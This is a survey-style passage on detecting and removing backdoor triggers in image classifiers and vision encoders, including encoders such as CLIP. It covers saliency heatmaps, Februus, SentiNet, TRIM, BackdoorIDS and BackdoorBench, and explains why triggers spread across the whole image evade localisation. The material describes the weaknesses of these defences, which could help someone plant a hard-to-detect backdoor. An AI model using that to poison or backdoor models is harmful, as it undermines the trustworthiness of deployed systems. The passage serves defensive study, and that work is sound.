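A conspicuous patch in an image can have no effect on the classifier's prediction. Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, trained networks with two patches: a decoy that appeared with correct labels and a true trigger that appeared with the attacker's target label. In the version with small patches, the decoy alone produced the target label in 0.02% of images, and the true trigger in 98.35%. A good heatmap should highlight the trigger but not the decoy.

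Xplain is a variant of Integrated Gradients, which starts from a reference picture $x'$, often completely black, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real picture $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is:

$$H_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference picture to 1 at the real one. Kumari and colleagues point out that the gradients often become tiny over much of this path, even for pixels the network depends on. Xplain adds noise to the pictures along the path to keep the gradients changing, and adds the reference picture a second time to make the result depend less on that picture.

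The formula also gives a score of zero to any pixel that is black in both the input and the reference picture, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero. With a black reference picture, a black trigger such as the single pixel that Nwadike and colleagues planted in chest X-rays would get a score of zero. Xplain's published formula keeps this factor, so it does not solve this problem.

In the decoy test, the four other variants of Integrated Gradients highlighted the decoy too strongly, and Kumari and colleagues report that Xplain did not. They found the same in networks that predicted the target class only when both patches were present. In the small-patch version, either patch alone produced the target class in at most 3.39% of images, and the two together did so in 98.94%.

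The evidence that Xplain locates triggers is visual. Its published scores measure how well it ranks pixels on ordinary photographs, and there are no overlap scores or recovery rates for triggers. The comparison also leaves out Grad-CAM. It is useful here mainly for its decoy test, which would show whether Grad-CAM responds to a patch's effect or only to its presence. Measurements with single triggers cannot distinguish the two.

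### Planted triggers as a test in 2026

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses planted triggers to test another kind of explanation, which traces a prediction back to the training images behind it. Its CIFAR-10 network has a different 3×3 trigger for each class, and each trigger shifts the prediction to the next class. Given a triggered test image, a method should retrieve the poisoned training images responsible, and the best method found nearly all of them. Such a method could help a defender who has the training data, but it doesn't locate the trigger within an image.

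Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published Grad-CAM heatmaps of backdoored ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks. In triggered images, the heat was on the trigger patches or scattered around them. It returned to the traffic sign or the fish after their system painted over the trigger. They used the heatmaps as illustrations and did not measure how much the heat overlapped the patches.

### Why a badly outlined trigger can still be removed

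These scores seem hard to reconcile with Februus, which used Grad-CAM to reduce attack success to almost zero on four datasets. Part of the explanation is that removing a trigger does not require outlining it accurately. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's region around the smallest corner trigger was about six times the trigger's size, and restoring that region corrected every image. Februus also tends to remove more than necessary, because it removes as much of each image as clean accuracy allows.

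The two kinds of test also count success differently. The recovering rate counts only images that get the correct label, while the attack success rate counts images that still get the target label. If the network assigns an image to some third class after the cut, that is a failure for the defense under the recovering rate but a success for it under the attack success rate.

A tight cut can fail because it leaves part of the trigger in the image. Lin and colleagues show an example on AlexNet in which the highlighted region covered almost all of a small trigger, but the few remaining pixels still produced the target class. They conclude that removing triggers with saliency methods remains difficult. Zhou and colleagues also attribute Februus's failure on a VGG-16 face network to leftover trigger pixels.

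Widening the cut is a simple remedy if the heatmap has found at least part of the trigger. If it marks a 16×16 region inside a 40×40 trigger, the overlap is 0.16, and cutting only that region would leave most of the trigger in place. Adding 24 pixels on every side covers the whole trigger wherever the region lies within it. The cut is then 64×64 pixels, about 8% of a 224×224 picture, and a good repainting network can often fill it. The enlarged rectangle in which Zhou and colleagues search for the trigger serves the same purpose.

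Cutting out a wider area is much less likely to help when the heatmap highlights the wrong object. In one test by Subramanya and colleagues, a hidden trigger made a ResNet-50 classify 42% of mountain bike images as iPods. After they covered the hottest point with a black square, the figure rose to 62%, probably because the square hid part of the bike but not the trigger.

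## Triggers that occupy no particular place in the image

Some triggers have no particular position in the image, so it is impossible to measure how well a heatmap locates them. These triggers either change the whole image slightly or consist of a property that ordinary objects can also have, so there is no small foreign region for the heatmap to mark.

### Kinds of spread-out trigger

When a blended trigger covers the whole image, every pixel contains a little of the trigger picture, so hiding one part of the image leaves most of the trigger in place.

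A warping trigger shifts the pixels slightly without adding anything to the picture. Straight edges bend a little, but there is no separate pattern to cut out.

Other triggers change an image's colours or its frequency content. A colour trigger might tint the entire image. Frequency content describes how much of an image consists of broad, gradual changes (low frequencies) and how much consists of fine detail (high frequencies). Strengthening one frequency alters pixels throughout the image.

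A trigger can also be a natural property of the object, such as glasses or a facial expression. It may well have a location, but the classifier should be using that part of the image anyway, so heat there would not look suspicious. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for networks that detect manipulated faces. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, the heat lay in the lower right corner of the image, outside the face. With triggers made of natural facial features, it lay on the mouth or covered the whole face.

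### Invisible triggers and triggers without a location

Whether people can see a trigger is a separate matter from whether it has a location:

| | In one region | Across the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | A sticker on a stop sign | A strong colour tint |
| Hard to see | A faint patch in a corner | A slight warp |

Grad-CAM can in principle find a faint patch that a person might miss, because the heatmap depends on the network's feature maps. If a filter responds to the patch, the patch can produce a hot spot. A tint across the whole image is obvious to a viewer, but no particular region of the heatmap corresponds to it.

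*BackdoorBench* also treats visibility and coverage as separate properties, but the two are closely correlated in its attacks. Of the 20 attacks in the 2024 version, seven use a visible trigger confined to one region. The other 13 use triggers that cover the whole image, and 12 of these count as invisible. If a defence does badly on the invisible triggers, readers cannot tell from the results whether the cause was the triggers' faintness or their spread.

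How easily people can see a trigger may not predict how clearly it shows up on a heatmap. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared saliency methods, including several related to Grad-CAM, on triggers of varying strength. The methods had more difficulty with the more visible triggers, which surprised the researchers.

The name "Blended" is also ambiguous. In the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues describe blending as a way to make a patch trigger less visible, but the trigger in their own tests is a cartoon picture laid over the entire image. Other researchers may use the name for a small, semi-transparent patch, which is a localised trigger.

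### The 4×4 example with the trigger everywhere

The small network from the earlier example shows what happens to the heatmap. In that example, a sticker in the corner produced a value of 3 in one cell of the trigger map. Now suppose that a spread-out trigger produces 0.1875 in each of the 16 cells:

```
Object map        Trigger map
0  0  0  0        0.1875  0.1875  0.1875  0.1875
0  2  2  0        0.1875  0.1875  0.1875  0.1875
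0  2  2  0        0.1875  0.1875  0.1875  0.1875
0  0  0  0        0.1875  0.1875  0.1875  0.1875
```

The trigger map's average is 0.1875, the same as with the sticker. The network uses only the averages, so the scores do not change. The target class still beats "dog" by 1.75 to 0.81, so the backdoor works as well as before.

The heatmap is completely different. In the target's heatmap, the trigger adds 8/16 × 0.1875 = 1.5/16 to every cell, and the dog adds 1/16 to each of the four cells it occupies. Leaving out the common factor of 1/16, the two heatmaps are:

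```
Target class              Dog
1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5        0  0     0     0
1.5  2.5  2.5  1.5        0  3.81  3.81  0
1.5  2.5  2.5  1.5        0  3.81  3.81  0
1.5  1.5  1.5  1.5        0  0     0     0
```

The heatmap for the target class is now hottest over the dog. After scaling, the dog has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0.6, so a 15% threshold keeps the whole image. Someone looking at this heatmap would probably conclude that the network based its answer on the dog.

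Yet the trigger contributes 24 of the 28 units of heat, as much as the sticker did. Even on the dog, it contributes 1.5 of the 2.5 units. The heatmap sums the contributions in each cell, so it does not show which feature map they came from.

A defender checking incoming images has no clean copies to compare them with. A clean copy would reveal the trigger, because its heatmap for the target class has no heat in the background. The total heat doesn't help either, because in this network it equals the target's score, 28/16 = 1.75, which the defender already knows.

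### SentiNet and Februus on the same picture

SentiNet starts with a mask of everything above 15% of the heatmap's maximum, which here is the entire picture. It then looks for other classes. If the network classifies a segment around the dog as "dog", SentiNet subtracts the dog's mask, leaving a wide frame of 12 cells around it. That gives it two suspect regions to test, the whole picture and the frame.

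When the mask covers an entire triggered picture, pasting the masked region onto a clean image replaces that image, so the network answers with the target class every time. A clean photograph whose mask filled the frame would also replace the image beneath it. SentiNet relies on its noise test to separate such cases, but noise over the whole picture leaves the network nothing to recognise. The network's confidence therefore drops, and the triggered picture looks like a large, harmless object.

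The frame has much the same problem because it hides three quarters of each clean image. It would stand out only if most of the clean images had their object in the uncovered centre, where the object would stay visible when the frame was filled with noise. Chou and colleagues saw a similar weakness with large, semi-transparent patches.

Februus cuts out the hottest region. With the cut-off of 0.7 that Doan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 and for faces, it would remove the dog and leave the trigger in the other 12 cells:

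| Picture | Dog score | Target score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with the trigger everywhere | 0.81 | 1.75 | Target |
| After cutting out the dog | −0.14 | 1.13 | Target |
| After repainting the dog perfectly, without the trigger | 0.86 | 1.38 | Target |

Even a perfect repainting does not help, because the remaining three quarters of the trigger are enough to activate the backdoor. With the cut-off of 0.5 used for the Belgian traffic signs, Februus would remove the entire picture, leaving nothing to guide the repainting.

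Tests on real networks point the same way. When May and colleagues applied Februus to two whole-image triggers, most of the attacks still succeeded.

### When a whole-image trigger does disturb the heatmap

Real feature maps are unlikely to respond as evenly as the one in the example. A warp affects edges but hardly changes a clear sky, and a faint overlay may be easier to detect on a plain background than on fur.

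Suppose the trigger map has a value of 0.25 in the 12 cells around the dog and zero on the dog itself. Its average is still 0.1875 and the scores are the same, but the target's heat is now 2 in every background cell and 1 on the dog. A person could notice that something was wrong because the background is hotter than the object, even though the heatmap would not show what the trigger was.

*FIBA* (2021), a paper on backdoors in medical image analysis, reports that Grad-CAM showed abnormal regions in images altered by WaNet, a warp that affects the whole picture, and in images with patches or blended triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) also reports that Grad-CAM picked out blended triggers, though these may have been faint patches. Papers that propose new triggers, including these two, often show heatmaps that their own trigger leaves unchanged. A few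 figures without error rates can show that Grad-CAM sometimes misses a trigger and sometimes finds one, but not how often it does either.

Other saliency methods provide a little numerical evidence. NeuronInspect, which compares pixel-gradient heatmaps across classes, only just detected a model with a faint whole-image trigger. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that networks with whole-image triggers often relied on small, scattered parts of them, which would also make the heatmaps uneven. However, the four methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested failed to mark a blurred background that the tested networks relied on.

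An attacker who controls training can also make a model produce misleading heatmaps, so a normal-looking heatmap does not prove that the model is clean.

### Evidence from defenders' benchmarks

*BackdoorBench* should give a fairer picture because the researchers who ran it had no trigger of their own to promote. The benchmark includes Grad-CAM on the grounds that the heatmaps can show whether a trigger activates the backdoor.

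Wu and colleagues produced heatmaps for a ResNet-18 variant trained with 5% of the images poisoned, on CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and a reduced version of ImageNet. They picked one triggered test image at random and published its heatmaps under various attacks and defences. Random selection is better than choosing a convincing example, but a single image cannot provide a detection rate, and they don't score how well the heatmaps matched the trigger. Their code also uses a variant called FullGrad instead of standard Grad-CAM, so even a clear result would not apply directly to the standard method.

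A different tool in the same collection is better suited to triggers without a location. The frequency saliency map shows which frequencies support the class score, not which regions do. It starts from a Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture $x$ as a sum of waves. Let $\tilde{x}(u,v)$ be the strength of the wave with $u$ cycles down the picture and $v$ cycles across it. For one colour channel of a picture $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, the map is based on:

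$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \tilde{x}(u,v)} = \sum_{h}\sum_{w} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x(h,w)}\; e^{2\pi i\left(\frac{uh}{H}+\frac{vw}{W}\right)}$$

The right-hand side contains the ordinary pixel gradients, so the method adds no new information about the network. It rearranges the gradients so that a contribution spread thinly over every pixel can show up as a strong response at a few frequencies. The software then averages over the colour channels and scales the result to between 0 and 1.

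Most of the backdoored networks responded mainly to high frequencies, but one whose trigger consisted of smooth changes responded more to low ones. Two whole-image triggers that looked alike in the picture, one of them the WaNet warp, gave clearly different frequency maps. Wu and colleagues see this as a possible basis for detection but leave it for later work. A detector could not rely on a strong response to high frequencies alone, because an ordinary patch trigger also produced one.

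The benchmark has better numbers for complete defences. It rates each one by how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and how much accuracy on clean images it costs:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

Both $\Delta$ terms are reductions, written as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without losing accuracy scores 1. In the 2024 version, most defences scored well against the simple patch trigger. Most scored low against the whole-image blended trigger on all four datasets, even though it is one of the oldest attacks in the collection.

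Spreading a trigger across the image does not necessarily weaken it. In a small ImageNet test with one in 1,000 training images poisoned, Wu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 75.86% for the patch trigger and 98.59% for the blended trigger. The two networks were almost equally accurate on clean images.

Most published defences were tested under easier conditions. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations used visible patches, and that more than 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% were tested on the full ImageNet. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using five attacks that included a blended trigger and the WaNet warp, defences did substantially worse on harder datasets and against less conspicuous attacks than their published results suggested. The review covers defences of every kind and does not measure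 Grad-CAM specifically, but it is a reason to distrust high detection rates in general.

### Repainting one segment at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed TRIM, their system for repainting an image segment by segment, to handle varied triggers without a heatmap or clean images.

TRIM uses a general-purpose segmentation model to divide the picture into regions, and skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture. It repaints each remaining region separately and marks the region as suspicious if the prediction changes. It then returns to the original picture and repaints all the suspicious regions together.

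To save time, TRIM keeps a numerical description $z$ of every region it has tested. It compares each new region $i$ with a stored region $j$ using:

$$\kappa(z_i, z_j) = \exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2\right)$$

The result is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by $\gamma$. If the result is above 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier verdict. After 1,000 images, it had to repaint only 10.23% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

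These are the results by type of trigger. All are for CIFAR-10 except the last row, which is for ImageNet-10:

| Trigger | Attack success, before / after | Accuracy on clean images, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.17% / 3.30% | 91.29% / 87.22% |
| Blended | 100% / 6.13% | 90.98% / 87.87% |
| Simulated physical patch | 99.99% / 4.70% | 93.72% / 84.50% |
| Patch with correct training labels | 99.01% / 1.16% | 92.03% / 82.53% |
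| Patch of varying appearance or position | 93.53% / 3.56% | 91.41% / 87.01% |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56% / 3.45% | 89.73% / 84.13% |
| Trigger in several pieces | 88.21% / 2.03% | 86.45% / 84.56% |
| Different trigger for each image | 98.12% / 16.34% | 90.56% / 86.03% |
| Visible object that suits the scene | 91.61% / 5.13% | 84.17% / 78.73% |

The paper describes all the triggers in its main comparison as 3×3 pixels, including the blended one. If that is right, the blended trigger was a tiny faint patch that TRIM could remove by repainting a single region, so the result is not evidence that TRIM can handle whole-image triggers. The blended trigger was still the hardest of the basic types, with more attacks surviving on all six datasets than with the plain patch or the simulated physical trigger.

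TRIM did worst when every image had a different trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that such triggers rarely match a stored description and are harder to isolate. They also say that TRIM does not mark a weak trigger when a stronger one in the same picture is enough to maintain the prediction by itself, because repainting the weak one does not change the prediction.

This difficulty is greatest when the trigger covers the whole picture, because each region carries only part of the trigger and the rest can still change the answer. In the spread-out 4×4 example, TRIM would have to remove the trigger from nine of the 16 cells, leaving the dog intact, before the answer changed back to "dog". That is more than half the picture, and TRIM's limit is a quarter. TRIM tests the regions separately, so it would mark none of them.

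TRIM performed worse when it was allowed to repaint more of the picture. In a test on ImageNet-10 with a patch trigger, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the setting that controls this from 0.15 to 0.50. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.5% to 38.2%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 3.6% to 12.1%.

TRIM therefore does not use the heatmap, but it still relies on the heatmap's assumption that a limited region of the image controls the classifier's output. Its published tests include no warping, colour-change or frequency triggers.

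### Masking the picture step by step

*BackdoorIDS* describes a detector that does not need the trigger to be in one place. It checks the images given to a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other software to use. When a picture contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder produces an embedding that leads to the attacker's chosen answer.

The detector masks more and more of a picture and tracks how its embedding changes. A clean picture's embedding depends on many features, so it changes gradually. While a trigger is active, the embedding barely depends on the rest of the picture, so masking other parts has little effect. Once enough of the trigger is masked, it stops working, the encoder responds to the real content again, and the embedding jumps. The researchers expect this jump with both patch and whole-image triggers, once masking has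 affected almost half of the trigger.

*BackdoorIDS* tests a picture in four steps:

1. It divides the picture into a 16×16 grid and hides the squares one after another in random order, stopping when three quarters are hidden.
2. It runs the encoder on each version to get a sequence of embeddings $e_0, e_1, e_2, \dots$
3. It measures the average distance $\tilde{P}$ between the first five embeddings, using the cosine distance, which compares their directions.
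4. It groups the whole sequence with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying within a given radius of each other. The radius is $s\tilde{P}$, where $s$ is a fixed multiplier.

If the embeddings form one group, the picture passes. If they form more than one, the detector flags it.

The radius adapts to each picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $s$ is 5 and the first five embeddings of a triggered picture are 0.001 apart on average. The radius is then 0.005, so a jump of 0.2 splits the sequence in two. If the first five embeddings of a clean picture are 0.01 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, and later steps of 0.02 stay within it.

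The tests covered four attacks, one of them on two encoders:

| Attack | Trigger | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | White patch | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | White patch | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | Computed patch | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | Computed patch | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | Whole image | 97.00% | 23.78% |

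*BackdoorIDS* detected the whole-image trigger most often. Two other detectors flagged 41% and 7% of the same images, with slightly more false alarms. After *BackdoorIDS* removed the images it flagged, 3% of the attacks still worked, compared with 44% and 82% after two purification methods that treat the entire image without searching for a trigger.

This is the strongest result for a whole-image trigger among these methods, but it rests on one trigger and 100 triggered images. The false alarms are also a serious problem. The detector flagged about 452 of the 1,900 clean test images while catching 97 attacks, so a defender who rejected every flagged image would lose nearly a quarter of the legitimate ones.

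Some settings reduce the false alarms. With an 8×8 grid, the false alarm rate for the vision transformer fell from 25.76% to 6.67%, but detection also fell, from 95.84% to 86.4%. A larger $s$ has a similar effect. The researchers chose $s = 5$ for small encoders and $s = 50$ for large pre-trained ones by experiment, and a defender with an unfamiliar encoder would have to guess.

The detection rate for Drupe is low partly because the scoring counts missed images even when the attack failed on them. The attack worked on only 48.98% of the triggered images that the detector missed, compared with 89.51% of those it caught. Image compression was a more serious weakness. On the BadCLIP transformer, detection failed completely when the JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100.

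For the whole-image attack on a captioning model, the check added 3.2 seconds per image to the model's own 9.9 seconds. With the small encoders, it took about 0.03 seconds.

*BackdoorIDS* assumes that the trigger dominates the embedding and then fails abruptly as more of the image is masked, but it does not assume that the trigger is concentrated in one place. The trigger in the spread-out 4×4 example would not fail abruptly. If the masking hid the dog and the trigger at the same rate, their contributions would shrink proportionally, and the target class would keep its lead until nothing was left. The BadVision results suggest that real encoders can have a sharper threshold, at least for the trigger tested there.

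A trigger that is a natural property of the object, such as a facial expression, may be even harder to detect. Hiding the face also hides the expression, so there may be no stage at which the trigger has stopped working but enough of the face remains for the embedding to jump. The *BackdoorIDS* tests did not include such a trigger.
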